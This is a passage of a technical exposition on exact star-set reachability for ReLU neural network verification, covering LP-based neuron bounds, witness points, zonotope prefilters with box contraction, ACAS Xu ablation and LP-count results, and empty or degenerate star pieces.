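The step for a neuron depends on which signs its pre-activation takes over the current star. In the example layer a simple formula gave the ranges, because each $\alpha_j$ runs freely between $-1$ and 1 over the square. After the first cut this is no longer true. Neuron 3 reaches 2.5 on the square but only 1.5 on the side where $z_1 \le 0$, and the formula still gives 2.5 there. In general, finding the range of neuron $i$ takes two linear programs:

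$$l_i = c_i + \min_{C\alpha \le d} V_i\alpha, \qquad u_i = c_i + \max_{C\alpha \le d} V_i\alpha.$$

The solver optimizes only $V_i\alpha$, and the program adds the constant $c_i$ afterwards. Without this constant, neuron 4 would look unstable because $0.5\alpha_1$ lies between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, but the neuron's true range is $-1.5$ to $-0.5$.

### Why the two optima give the exact range

Every $\alpha$ that satisfies the predicate produces a pre-activation the neuron can take, so the LPs optimize only over reachable values. If the star is bounded and not empty, $z_i$ attains its minimum $l_i$ and its maximum $u_i$ in the region $C\alpha \le d$. The region is convex, so it contains the segment between a minimum point and a maximum point. Along that segment, $z_i$ changes continuously from $l_i$ to $u_i$ and takes every value in between. The neuron's pre-activations over the star are therefore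 exactly the interval $[l_i, u_i]$. The neuron is active if $l_i \ge 0$, inactive if $u_i \le 0$, and unstable if $l_i < 0 < u_i$.

One can check a solver's answer by hand. For neuron 2, the side where $z_1 \ge 0$ is the triangle with corners $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in the $\alpha$ plane. Its predicate includes $\alpha_1 \le 1$ and $-\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \le -1$. Doubling the first inequality and adding the second gives $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \le 1$, so $z_2$ cannot exceed 1. It equals 1 at $(1,0)$, so the maximum is 1. By linear programming duality, whenever an optimum exists, some combination of the constraints proves it in this way, and most solvers can output the multipliers.

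### What the LPs cost

The time needed to solve one LP depends on the number of predicate variables and constraints. Because the cuts add constraints, solving times rise from layer to layer, as Tran and colleagues note. A layer with $n$ neurons needs $2n$ LPs per star, since each neuron's range has two ends, though they give the count as $n$.

Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2024) point out in *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification* that interior-point algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time. The popular simplex algorithm, which moves from corner to corner of the feasible region, works well in practice but does not have this guarantee.

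For networks with few inputs, the number of LPs matters more than the difficulty of each one. On seven ACAS Xu instances from properties φ3 and φ4, the same authors counted between 38,748 and 91,762 LP calls per instance for neuron bounds when they used stars alone. For the instance with 38,748 calls, they timed the commercial solver Gurobi on a simplified constraint system in the same variables. At the measured speed of about 0.17 milliseconds per call, all the calls would take about 6.6 seconds.

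The number of linear programs grows with the number of stars, because the procedure tests a neuron separately on each star. Algorithms that list the cells between hyperplanes scale similarly. *Accelerating ERM for data-driven algorithm design using output-sensitive techniques* (2022) gives the running time of one such algorithm as $O(t\,d\,R \cdot \mathrm{LP})$, for $t$ hyperplanes in $d$ dimensions that form $R$ cells, where $\mathrm{LP}$ is the time for one linear program. For a ReLU layer, $t$ corresponds to the number of neurons and $R$ to the number of stars.

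### Feasibility tests and ranges

Bak and colleagues compare three ways of finding a neuron's sign, which they call Copy, Bounds and Sim.

The Copy method makes two copies of the star, adds $z_i \ge 0$ to one and $z_i \le 0$ to the other, and uses an LP solver to check whether each contains any points. If both do, it treats the neuron as unstable. The solver can stop at the first point it finds instead of looking for an optimum. But the method has to copy the star even if no split follows, and each test has a different list of constraints.

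Bounds computes $l_i$ and $u_i$ over the original star. This is more information than the exact method needs, because the cut at neuron 3 is the same whether $z_3$ goes down to $-1.5$ or only to $-0.01$. But the two LPs differ only in what they optimise, so a simplex solver can start the second from the solution of the first. Bounds was faster than Copy in Bak and colleagues' tests on ACAS Xu.

The two can disagree on whether to split when a range ends exactly at zero, but both results are exact. Over the half of the square with $\alpha_1 \ge 0$, the first coordinate of the diamond, $1 + \alpha_1 + \alpha_2$, reaches its minimum of 0 only at $\alpha = (0,-1)$. Copy finds this point when it tests $z \le 0$, so it splits the star and creates a one-point piece. Bounds finds that the minimum is 0 and leaves the star whole.

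Copy and Bounds each take two LPs per neuron, but a program can skip the second LP if the first bound determines the sign. In the example layer, starting with the upper bounds reduces the count from eight LPs to seven, because $u_4 = -0.5$ means neuron 4 is inactive. Starting with the lower bounds still takes eight, since all four are negative.

### The witness point

To avoid this guesswork, Sim stores a known point of the star, called a witness point, and uses the signs of its coordinates to choose which bound to compute. Let $\hat\alpha$ satisfy the star's predicate, and let $\hat z_i = c_i + V_i\hat\alpha$ be the $i$-th coordinate of the witness point.

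- If $\hat z_i > 0$, compute only $l_i$. The neuron is active if $l_i \ge 0$ and unstable otherwise.
- If $\hat z_i < 0$, compute only $u_i$. The neuron is inactive if $u_i \le 0$ and unstable otherwise.
- If $\hat z_i = 0$, compute $l_i$. If it is 0, the neuron is active. If it is negative, compute $u_i$ as well.

This is correct because $\hat\alpha$ belongs to the star, so $l_i \le \hat z_i \le u_i$. If $\hat z_i > 0$, then $u_i > 0$, and the program needs only $l_i$ to decide whether the neuron also takes a negative value. If $\hat z_i < 0$, then $l_i < 0$, and the program needs only $u_i$ to decide whether the neuron also takes a positive value. If $\hat z_i = 0$, the witness gives neither a positive nor a negative value, so the program may need both bounds.

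This argument only works if the witness stays inside its star, so each operation has to preserve that:

1. At the start, any point of the input set will do. For a box, Bak and colleagues use the middle, and for other sets an LP can find a point. The star's centre $c$ is not always a safe choice, because it can lie outside the set.
2. An affine map leaves the predicate as it was, so $\hat\alpha$ still satisfies it. Bak and colleagues store the point $\hat x = c + V\hat\alpha$ instead of $\hat\alpha$, and replace it with $W\hat x + b$. This is the same point, since $(Wc + b) + WV\hat\alpha = W\hat x + b$.
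3. A projection also leaves the predicate as it was. A program that stores $\hat x$ sets its $i$-th coordinate to zero.
4. A split creates two stars, and each needs a witness. Suppose $\hat z_i > 0$ and the LP found a minimum $l_i < 0$ at the point $\alpha^*$. The old witness satisfies $z_i \ge 0$ and goes to the positive side. The point $\alpha^*$ satisfies all the old constraints and $z_i \le 0$, so it goes to the negative side. If $\hat z_i < 0$, the old witness goes to the negative side and the point where $z_i$ is largest goes to the positive side. If $\hat z_i = 0$, the program has solved both LPs, and each side gets the optimum that lies in it.

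A new witness therefore never costs an extra LP, because the LP that reveals the need for a split also supplies the missing point.

A program can easily assign the two witnesses to the wrong sides, but the output set will still be correct. The program marks a neuron active only when $l_i \ge 0$ and inactive only when $u_i \le 0$, and both conclusions hold whatever the witness is. A bad witness can only make a stable neuron look unstable, and the union stays exact after the unnecessary cut. Suppose, for example, that the star with $z_1 \ge 0$ is stored with the witness $(-1,-1)$, which lies outside it. At that point $z_3 = -1.5$, so the program computes only the maximum, 2.5, and concludes that neuron 3 is unstable. It then cuts the star and gets an empty piece on the negative side.

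A similar method lists the cells of a hyperplane arrangement. *Nonparametric maximum likelihood methods for binary response models with random coefficients* (Gu and Koenker, 2018) describes an algorithm by Rada and Černý that stores one interior point for each cell. When a new hyperplane is added, the stored point shows that the cell has points on one side of it, and one LP tests the other side. The LP maximizes the margin $\varepsilon$ by which a point satisfies every inequality. If the largest $\varepsilon$ is positive, the hyperplane creates a new cell and the solution becomes its stored point.

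Gu and Koenker reduce the number of LPs further by first finding which cells the new hyperplane crosses, using the points where it meets the earlier hyperplanes. In the plane, the 50th line then needs at most 50 LPs instead of up to 1,226. But the number of these points grows quickly with the dimension. In five dimensions, as for ACAS Xu, the 50th hyperplane can have 211,876 of them.

### Counting LPs in the example layer

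With the witness $\hat\alpha = (0,0)$, the pre-activations in the example layer are $\hat z = (-1, 0, 0.5, -1)$. Finding the status of all four neurons over the square then takes five LPs:

| Neuron | Witness value | Bounds computed | Where the optimum occurs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Highest, 1 | $(1,1)$ | Unstable |
| 2 | 0 | Lowest, −2; highest, 2 | $(-1,1)$; $(1,-1)$ | Unstable |
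| 3 | 0.5 | Lowest, −1.5 | $(-1,-1)$ | Unstable |
| 4 | −1 | Highest, −0.5 | Anywhere with $\alpha_1 = 1$ | Inactive |

Computing both bounds for every neuron would take eight LPs. Only neuron 2 needs two, because its witness value happens to be zero at this starting point. With $\hat\alpha = (0.5, 0)$ the values are $(-0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.75)$, and four LPs are enough.

Even at $(0,0)$, a program could skip both LPs for neuron 2. The origin lies strictly inside the square, so a small step in the direction $(1,-1)$ stays inside and makes $z_2$ positive, and a small step the other way makes it negative. The same reasoning applies whenever the witness satisfies every constraint strictly and row $V_i$ is not zero. This shortcut rarely helps after a split, because the new witnesses are LP optima, which lie on the boundary of the region.

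The saving is possible because exact splitting needs only signs, while the over-approximate method needs both ends of an unstable neuron's range to place its triangle. The approximate star method in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* solves two LPs for each neuron.

### Early or late bounding

The procedure can compute each neuron's bounds when it reaches that neuron, or compute bounds for the whole layer at once. Bak and colleagues call the second approach "eager". It finds the status of every neuron immediately after applying the weights and bias, and stores the results. After a split, it rechecks only the later neurons that were unstable in the parent star, in both halves.

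It can leave out the stable neurons because a split only removes points. In each half, a neuron's lowest value cannot fall and its highest value cannot rise. A neuron that is active or inactive in the parent therefore keeps that status in both halves and in all their later pieces. An unstable neuron may still become stable, as neuron 3 does where $z_1 \ge 0$.

The better choice depends on the layer and on the order of its neurons. For the example layer, starting from the witness $(0,0)$, the total number of LPs is:

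| Order of neurons | Late, both bounds | Late, witness | Early, both bounds | Early, witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 26 | 15 | 20 | 13 |
| 4, 3, 1, 2 | 14 | 10 | 20 | 15 |

In the first order, early bounding needs fewer LPs because of neuron 4. One LP over the square shows that the neuron is inactive, whereas late bounding with a witness has to show this six times, once for each star. In the second order, neuron 4 comes first and takes one LP with either method. Early bounding then needs more LPs, because it calculates bounds for neurons 1 and 2 over the square and again after the cuts.

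Early bounding does fewer than twice as many status checks as late bounding for any neuron. If there are $s$ stars when the procedure reaches the neuron, late bounding checks its status $s$ times. The splits that produced these stars form a binary tree with $s$ leaves and $2s - 1$ nodes in total, and early bounding checks the status at most once per node. If the neuron is stable from the start, early bounding does one check instead of $s$.

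Early bounding also uses some memory, since the program copies the stored bounds at every split. An ACAS Xu layer has 100 bounds, two for each neuron. In the last layers, where the centre, basis matrix and constraints can contain more than 2,000 numbers, the bounds add about 5% to each copy.

Tran and colleagues' pseudocode never updates its bounds within a layer. For the example layer, it solves eight LPs to compute the bounds, or five with a witness. Two of the eight pieces it produces are empty, and finding them takes one feasibility LP per piece, which brings the total to 16 LPs, or 13 with a witness.

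On ACAS Xu, most neurons appear to be stable when the procedure tests them, which favours early bounding. In the seven instances that Bak, Dohmen and colleagues examined, only about 2% to 7% of the LP calls involved neurons that could take both signs. In the 2020 tests, early bounding was slightly faster than late bounding.

A program could avoid some LPs for neurons that take both signs by storing more than one witness. If a neuron has opposite signs at two points of a star, it is unstable, and no LP is needed to prove it. Bak, Dohmen and colleagues suggest tracking such points as future work. In the example layer, solving the five LPs over the square gives all four of its corners. If the program keeps these corners and the origin, it already has points of both signs for neurons 2 and 3 on the side where $z_1 \le 0$, and for neuron 3 on both of the pieces that the next cut makes there. For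 the order 1, 2, 3, 4, early bounding then takes eight LPs instead of 13.

Stored points cannot prove that a neuron is stable, because the proof requires a bound that holds over the whole star. Computing such a bound does not always take an LP. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of LPs by first estimating each neuron's range from the ranges of the predicate variables.

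## Avoiding linear programs with boxes and zonotopes

To estimate a neuron's range without an LP, a program needs a box around the predicate variables. The box consists of a lower limit $\underline\alpha_j$ and an upper limit $\overline\alpha_j$ for each $\alpha_j$ that hold everywhere in the star. It gives outer bounds on the pre-activation of neuron $i$:

$$\tilde l_i = c_i + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \min(V_{ij}\underline\alpha_j,\, V_{ij}\overline\alpha_j), \qquad \tilde u_i = c_i + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max(V_{ij}\underline\alpha_j,\, V_{ij}\overline\alpha_j).$$

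The smaller product uses the lower limit if $V_{ij}$ is positive and the upper limit if it is negative. Bak and colleagues compute these bounds first, in a step they call a prefilter, and run the LP solver only if the bounds do not determine the sign.

The points $c + V\alpha$ for all $\alpha$ in the box form a zonotope that contains the star and has the same centre and basis matrix. With five predicate variables, as in ACAS Xu, each bound takes five multiplications and five additions, far less work than solving even a small LP.

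### Why the result stays exact

Take any $\alpha$ that satisfies the star's predicate. It lies in the box, so $\alpha_j$ is between its two limits, and $V_{ij}\alpha_j$ is between $V_{ij}\underline\alpha_j$ and $V_{ij}\overline\alpha_j$. Summing over $j$ and adding $c_i$ gives

$$\tilde l_i \le z_i \le \tilde u_i.$$

This holds at every point of the star, including those where $z_i$ is smallest and largest, so the exact range $[l_i, u_i]$ lies inside $[\tilde l_i, \tilde u_i]$. If $\tilde l_i \ge 0$, the neuron is active over the star, and if $\tilde u_i \le 0$, it is inactive, so neither case needs an LP.

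If $\tilde l_i < 0 < \tilde u_i$, the neuron may still be stable, because the box can contain points that the predicate excludes. The program therefore solves an LP.

A witness point also reduces the computation the filter needs. If a neuron's value at the witness point is positive, the neuron cannot be inactive, so the program only needs to compute $\tilde l_i$ and, if $\tilde l_i$ is negative, solve an LP for $l_i$.

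For a box-shaped input set, the filter is exact until the first cut, because the predicate and the box are the same set until then. During this phase, a program could skip LPs even for unstable neurons. In the example layer, the formula gives the correct status of all four neurons over the square, and the corner of the box that produces each bound can serve as a witness point. Bak and colleagues' program still calls the solver whenever the bounds straddle zero.

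### Keeping the box valid

If the input set is a box, its limits are the starting values. For any other bounded input set, the program finds the limits by solving two LPs per variable, only once. Affine maps and projections don't change the predicate, and a split only removes points, so the box defined by these limits remains valid from layer to layer.

Bak and colleagues describe two ways of storing the zonotope. The first maps the cube $[-1,1]^m$, so the zonotope has its own centre and matrix, which the program has to update alongside the star's. The second, which they call an offset zonotope, gives each variable its own limits. The star and the zonotope can then share $c$ and $V$, and the program only has to store the limits separately. In an ACAS Xu layer, this adds 10 numbers per star instead of 300.

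A valid box can be much larger than the set it encloses. Cutting the example square at $z_1 \ge 0$ leaves a triangle with an eighth of its area, but the box is still the whole square. The filter then puts $z_3$ between $-1.5$ and $2.5$, although its true range on the triangle is $1.5$ to $2.5$, so the program has to solve an LP for a neuron that is active on the whole triangle. As the cuts accumulate, the filter determines fewer signs, and the program solves nearly as many LPs as it would without the filter, while also spending time on the filter itself.

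### Shrinking the box after a cut

Bak and colleagues therefore shrink the box each time they add a constraint, which they call domain contraction. Their simpler method, Contract-Simple, looks only at the old box and the new constraint. Write the constraint as $f\alpha \le g$, with $f_j$ as the coefficient of $\alpha_j$. The steps are:

1. Find the corner $v$ of the box where $f\alpha$ is smallest. Its coordinate $v_j$ is the lower limit $\underline\alpha_j$ if $f_j \ge 0$ and the upper limit $\overline\alpha_j$ if $f_j < 0$.
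2. Compute the slack $s = g - fv$. If $s$ is negative, no point of the box satisfies the constraint, and the piece is empty.
3. For each $j$ with $f_j > 0$, compute $\underline\alpha_j + s/f_j$. If this is less than $\overline\alpha_j$, make it the new upper limit.
4. For each $j$ with $f_j < 0$, compute $\overline\alpha_j + s/f_j$. If this is greater than $\underline\alpha_j$, make it the new lower limit.
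5. If $f_j = 0$, leave both limits as they are.

At any point of the box, the other variables contribute at least as much to $f\alpha$ as they do at $v$, so $\alpha_j$ can move away from $v_j$ only until its own contribution uses up the slack. The point at that distance from $v$ along the edge of the box still satisfies the constraint, so no smaller box contains every point that does. The steps never change the limits that define $v$, so the variables can be processed in any order and one pass is enough.

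For the star with $z_1 \ge 0$ in the example layer, the new constraint is $-\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \le -1$. The left side is smallest at the corner $v = (1,1)$, where it equals $-2$, so the slack is $-1 - (-2) = 1$. Both coefficients are $-1$, so step 4 gives each variable a lower bound of $1 + 1/(-1) = 0$. The box shrinks from $[-1,1]^2$ to $[0,1]^2$. Over this box, $z_3 = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + 0.5$ lies between $0.5$ and $2.5$, so neuron 3 is active and needs no LP.

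On the other side, where $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le 1$, the bounds stay the same. The sum is smallest at the corner $(-1,-1)$, where the slack is 3, so step 3 gives an upper limit of 2 for each variable, above the current limit of 1. The cut removes only a corner of the square, so the smallest box around what remains is still the whole square.

These two cases follow a general pattern. Over the box, $f\alpha$ takes values in an interval whose length is the sum of the variables' contributions $|f_j|(\overline\alpha_j - \underline\alpha_j)$. The cut keeps a slice of length $s$ at the lower end, and a limit of $\alpha_j$ moves only if $s$ is less than that variable's contribution. If five variables contribute equally, the box shrinks only if the cut keeps less than a fifth of the interval. With 784 equally contributing variables, one for each pixel of a small image, the cut must keep less than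 about 0.13%. Simple contraction therefore works best for networks with few inputs, or for cuts that depend mainly on one or two variables.

### Constraints that only work together

The second method, Contract-LP, minimises and maximises each predicate variable $\alpha_j$ under all of the star's constraints, which gives the smallest box that contains the region. With $m$ predicate variables, this takes $2m$ LPs for each half of a split.

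The star $\Theta_1$ in the example layer shows the difference. Its first cut, $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \ge 1$, shrinks the box to $[0,1]^2$. Its second cut, $\alpha_1 \ge \alpha_2$, leaves this box unchanged because the opposite corners $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ both satisfy it. Adding the two inequalities gives $2\alpha_1 \ge 1$, so $\alpha_1$ is at least $0.5$ everywhere in the star, and Contract-LP returns $[0.5,1] \times [0,1]$. The simple method still returns $[0,1]^2$, even if it is applied to the two constraints repeatedly and in any order.

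The smaller box can make an LP unnecessary in the next layer. Suppose a neuron there computes $0.5y_1 + 0.5y_2 + 0.2$ from the first two outputs. On $\Theta_1$ this equals $\alpha_1 - 0.3$. Over $[0,1]^2$ its range is $-0.3$ to $0.7$, which includes both signs, so an LP is needed to determine whether the neuron must be split. Over the tighter box the range is $0.2$ to $0.7$, so the neuron is active.

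Within the example layer itself, simple contraction already saves every LP that a prefilter can save. The table shows the number of sign LPs for the neuron order 1, 2, 3, 4, using the witness $(0,0)$ at the start:

| Prefilter | Late bounding | Early bounding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 13 |
| Box without contraction | 9 | 12 |
| Box with simple contraction | 7 | 11 |

The seven LPs that remain under late bounding all test neurons that really are unstable. With the filter, late bounding now needs fewer LPs than early bounding. Early bounding needed fewer before because it tested neuron 4 only once, but the box now settles neuron 4 on all six stars without an LP. Contract-LP would add 40 LPs, four for each of the ten halves produced by the five cuts, and would avoid none of the seven.

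### The ablation on ACAS Xu

Bak and colleagues measured what each of these changes contributes. They ran each variant on the 180 ACAS Xu instances of properties φ1 to φ4, with a limit of ten minutes per instance. The machine was a laptop with a 2.7 GHz Intel Xeon processor, and the LP solver was the free library GLPK. All the variants below search depth-first. The time columns are for network 1-1, on which all four properties hold, so the program had to go through every path:

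| Variant | Instances solved, of 180 | φ1 (s) | φ2 (s) | φ3 (s) | φ4 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility tests on two copies (Copy) | 124 | over 600 | over 600 | 526 | 150 |
| Both bounds by LP (Bounds) | 131 | 399 | 404 | 232 | 72 |
| Witness point (Sim) | 147 | 166 | 159 | 116 | 34 |
| Zonotope, then both bounds (Zono-Bounds) | 131 | 359 | 368 | 125 | 33 |
| Zonotope, then witness (Zono-Sim) | 147 | 159 | 165 | 80 | 22 |
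| Zono-Sim with early bounding (Eager) | 152 | 129 | 128 | 58 | 16 |
| Eager with LP contraction (Contract-LP) | 157 | 65 | 67 | 103 | 23 |
| Eager with simple contraction (Contract-Simple) | 166 | 50 | 46 | 58 | 16 |

From the first row to the last, the time falls by a factor of nine for φ3 and by a factor of at least twelve for φ1, on which the first variant did not finish.

The zonotope without contraction did not increase the number of solved instances, which stayed at 131 for Bounds and 147 for Sim. It saved time mostly on instances with small input sets. On φ3 with network 1-5, for example, it cut the time of Bounds from 42 to 10 seconds. It slowed some of the long φ1 runs. With network 4-4, Sim took 523 seconds and Zono-Sim took 584.

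Contraction helped on the harder instances. The simple version solved 14 more instances than Eager and was never slower than Contract-LP on instances that both finished. The additional φ1 and φ2 instances it solved over Contract-LP all had more work per path or more paths, so the time spent solving ten LPs per half adds up.

### Why LP contraction helps on φ1 but not on φ3

With five predicate variables, Contract-LP solves ten LPs for each half of a split. This reduces the total number of LPs roughly when the smaller box settles more than ten neurons that the old box would have left to the solver, before the next split triggers another contraction.

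On φ3, the box without contraction had already reduced the time of Bounds from 232 to 125 seconds, and simple contraction was no faster than Eager, with both taking 58 seconds. This left little time for Contract-LP to save, and its extra LPs raised the time to 103 seconds. On φ1, the original box determined few signs and reduced the time of Bounds only from 399 to 359 seconds. Most stable neurons still required the solver, so a tighter box could avoid many LPs, and Contract-LP halved the time from 129 to 65 seconds.

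The original box probably works so differently on the two properties because their input sets differ in size. φ3 confines the intruder to a narrow range of distances and angles, while φ1 limits the distance and the two speeds but leaves both angles free. A larger input set usually crosses more cuts, so each star ends up filling a smaller part of its original box. Bak and colleagues observe the same effect on the slowest instances in general, where the zonotope without contraction performs much like the witness method alone.

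These times also depend on the solver. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that GLPK is probably slower than the commercial solver Gurobi, and avoiding an LP saves less time when the solver is faster.

### Counting the LPs

LP counts do not have this problem. Bak, Dohmen and colleagues report them for their seven instances of φ3 and φ4, with and without prefilters. Their contraction method also uses LPs, but it avoids some of them. For each limit of the box, it stores a point of the star that lies on that limit. If a new cut leaves the point in the star, the limit cannot move and needs no LP.

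| Property, network | Sign LPs without a filter | With zonotope | With zonotope and LP contraction | LPs spent on contraction | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ3, 1-6 | 91,762 | 11,152 | 3,382 | 12,765 | 1,886 |
| φ3, 2-7 | 77,896 | 9,365 | 2,921 | 12,280 | 1,626 |
| φ3, 3-5 | 80,988 | 8,990 | 2,711 | 10,407 | 1,710 |
| φ3, 5-2 | 54,758 | 15,523 | 7,762 | 21,249 | 3,779 |
| φ4, 1-4 | 53,036 | 7,736 | 2,597 | 11,828 | 1,926 |
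| φ4, 2-7 | 38,748 | 3,851 | 1,249 | 5,533 | 753 |
| φ4, 5-9 | 68,750 | 8,814 | 2,952 | 9,906 | 1,591 |

The last column counts the tests on neurons that really take both signs. No prefilter can avoid these tests, because an outer bound can prove that a neuron is stable but not that it takes both signs.

Without contraction, the zonotope removes between 72% and 90% of the sign LPs. Contraction raises this to between 86% and 97%, but in all seven instances it requires more LPs than it saves. For φ3 on network 1-6, it avoids 7,770 sign LPs but solves 12,765 LPs to shrink the box. In total, the program solves between 45% and 87% more LPs with contraction than without it. This agrees with the slower times for φ3 and φ4 in the 2020 ablation. The seven instances do not include φ1, where contraction did save time.

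### Outer sets that are tighter than a box

Even the smallest enclosing box can give loose bounds. The smallest box around the part of the example square where $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le 1$ is the whole square, so no contraction method can shrink it. A later neuron that computes $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 - 1.2$ is inactive on that part, since its highest value there is $-0.2$, but the box gives an upper bound of $0.8$.

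Bak, Dohmen and colleagues tried two outer sets that can represent some slanted cuts. A hexatope limits differences of two variables, with constraints of the form $\alpha_i - \alpha_j \le b$. An octatope also limits their sums, with constraints of the form $\pm\alpha_i \pm \alpha_j \le b$. Both then apply the star's centre and basis matrix, as the zonotope does. In the example layer, all three cuts through the square have the octatope form, so an octatope would describe every piece exactly and give an upper bound of $-0.2$ for the neuron above. This works because the layer's weights are simple. A cut such as $0.7\alpha_1 + 0.2\alpha_2 \le 0.4$ does not have this form, so the octatope can only enclose the result.

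On the seven ACAS Xu instances, the tighter sets reduced the number of sign LPs a little further. For φ3 on network 1-6, the count fell from 3,382 with a contracted zonotope to 2,635 with a hexatope and 2,571 with an octatope, where the minimum was 1,886. But fitting these sets after each cut took 38,400 LPs for the hexatope and 115,200 for the octatope. In all seven instances, fitting the octatope alone took more LPs than the sign tests did without any filter.

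Bounding a neuron over an octatope is also harder than over a box, where a sum is enough. Bak, Dohmen and colleagues convert the problem into a minimum-cost flow problem, which means finding the lowest-cost way to send given quantities through a network. In theory this is easier than general linear programming, because the running time need not depend on the size of the numbers. In their test, however, a flow solver from the Python library networkx took about 1.9 milliseconds per call, about 11 times as long as Gurobi on the same constraints, and numerical problems made it fail on about 0.65% of the calls. The octatope therefore brought no overall speed-up, and they name faster contraction and better flow solvers as the next steps.

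### The prefilter in NNV

NNV has had a zonotope prefilter since 2021. With this filter, it ran 20 to 1,400 times faster than Reluplex. In a bachelor's thesis that builds on the star method, Link notes that stars were already faster than Reluplex without the filter. This speedup therefore includes the gain from using stars, so the ablation on ACAS Xu is better evidence of what the filter contributes.

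NNV also uses the zonotope prefilter outside exact analysis. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), for each instance NNV first searched for counterexamples, then tried a coarse approximation, then a tighter one with the prefilter, and finally, where possible, the exact method.

### Bounding many neurons at once

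The box formula suits hardware that performs many simple operations in parallel. Let $V^+$ be the basis matrix with its negative entries replaced by zero, and $V^-$ the basis matrix with its positive entries replaced by zero. The bounds for a whole layer are then

$$\tilde l = c + V^+\underline\alpha + V^-\overline\alpha, \qquad \tilde u = c + V^+\overline\alpha + V^-\underline\alpha.$$

Over the box $[0,1]^2$, a single calculation gives the example layer the bounds $\tilde l = (-1, -1, 0.5, -1)$ and $\tilde u = (1, 1, 2.5, -0.5)$, so neuron 3 is always active and neuron 4 is always inactive. Every star in a layer has a basis matrix of the same size, so a program can stack the matrices of many stars and bound all the stars together.

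LPs are harder to combine. The LPs for one star share the same constraints, so a program can set up the constraints once and pass the rows $V_i$ to the solver as a batch. Combining LPs from different stars is less convenient because the stars have different constraints, and usually different numbers of them.

n2v, a Python successor to NNV that entered the competition for the first time in 2026, includes a pipeline that solves LPs in batches with the solver HiGHS. It supports exact and approximate analysis with stars, and also works with zonotopes and boxes. In the competition, n2v solved 118 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, while NNV solved 177. Ladner and colleagues compare complete tools, which differ in much more than their LP code, so these figures do not show how much time batching saves.

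Graphics processors (GPUs) have so far been used less for bounding stars than for bounding zonotopes. In the 2026 competition, NNV ran all its star methods on the CPU and used the GPU only for a separate method with probabilistic guarantees. nnenum, the tool in which Bak and colleagues built their optimisations, also ran on the CPU and still used GLPK. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, passes batches of zonotopes through a network on a GPU. It splits inputs and neurons to tighten the enclosures, but does not compute an exact union of stars. vibecheck, a newer tool from the group behind nnenum, combines zonotopes and stars with a splitting procedure that runs on the GPU.

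## Empty pieces, shared boundaries and rounding errors

Splitting a star at a neuron produces an empty star if the neuron does not take both signs over the original star. The algorithm of Tran and colleagues does this at neuron 3 of the example layer, because it keeps using the ranges it found over the whole square. Two of its eight output stars therefore have the constraints $-\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \le -1$ and $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le -0.5$. Adding these gives $0 \le -1.5$, so no $\alpha$ satisfies both.

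An empty star adds no points, so the union is still exact. The safety check also still works, because an empty star cannot intersect the forbidden region. But empty stars make the algorithm slower. If $u$ neurons are unstable over a layer's input star, the algorithm always returns $2^u$ stars, wherever the cuts fall. For example, if the input is a line segment and ten neurons change sign at ten different points on it, only 11 of the 1,024 stars contain any points.

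### Finding empty stars

Splitting a star only adds constraints, so every piece of an empty star is also empty. A program that discards an empty star early avoids creating those pieces.

One remedy is to check each neuron's range again over the current star, as Bak and colleagues do. If $l_i < 0 < u_i$ over that star, $z_i$ takes both signs there, so neither half is empty and the program needs no separate test for emptiness. Antal and colleagues use ranges in the same way for activation functions with more than two linear parts, discarding any part whose interval does not overlap the neuron's range. On a bounded star the neuron takes every value in its range, so this finds all the empty parts.

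A program can also keep the old ranges and test each new star for feasibility with one LP. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the cuts in the example layer create two, then four, then eight stars, so the tests take 14 LPs. In the order 1, 3, 2, 4, they take 12, because the program discards an empty star after the cut at neuron 3 and does not split it at neuron 2. Storing a witness point with each star halves both numbers, because after a split the new star that contains the witness cannot be empty and needs no test.

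Testing only at the end of the layer takes eight LPs in either order. That is less work here, but only because the layer is so small. If the layer had ten more neurons that were unstable over the square, each empty star would split into 1,024 empty stars before the program tested any of them.

The next layer's handling of an empty star depends on how the program responds to an infeasible LP. Every LP over the star is infeasible, so a program that checks for this can discard the star at the first LP. A program that stores the conventional minimum over an empty set, $+\infty$, will treat every neuron as active and pass the star on without splitting it. A program that falls back on the box estimate when an LP fails does the most unnecessary work, because the box can still be as large as the original input set, so many neurons look unstable. With five such neurons per layer, the two empty stars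 from the example layer become 64 after one more layer and 2,048 after two.

A tight box can also show that a star is empty without solving an LP. After the cut at $z_1 \ge 0$, simple contraction shrinks the box to $[0,1]^2$. The smallest value of $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$ in this box is 0, so no point in it satisfies $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le -0.5$, and the star is empty. Over the original box the smallest value is $-2$, so the same test is inconclusive.

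### Points on the boundary

Both halves of a split can include the points with $z_i = 0$ only because ReLU is continuous, so the two halves give the same output there. Antal and colleagues also analyse the unit step function, which is usually defined as 0 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise. In the example layer, the input $\alpha = (0.5, 0.5)$ has $z_1 = 0$, so if neuron 1 used the step function, the output would be $(1, 0, 1.5, 0)$. A negative half that included its boundary would also contain this input but give $(0, 0, 1.5, 0)$. The layer cannot produce that output, because a first output of 0 requires $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 < 1$, which keeps the third output below 1.5.

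Even with ReLU, shared boundaries can create pieces that are not empty but have no interior. Suppose neuron 3 had the same weights and bias as neuron 1. After the cut at neuron 1, $z_3$ is never negative on the positive side, but it is zero along the line $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1$. A feasibility test for $z_3 \le 0$ therefore succeeds, and the star is split again, with one piece whose region is only a line segment. The same happens on the negative side. Together with the cut at neuron 2, this gives eight stars, none of them empty, where four would be enough.

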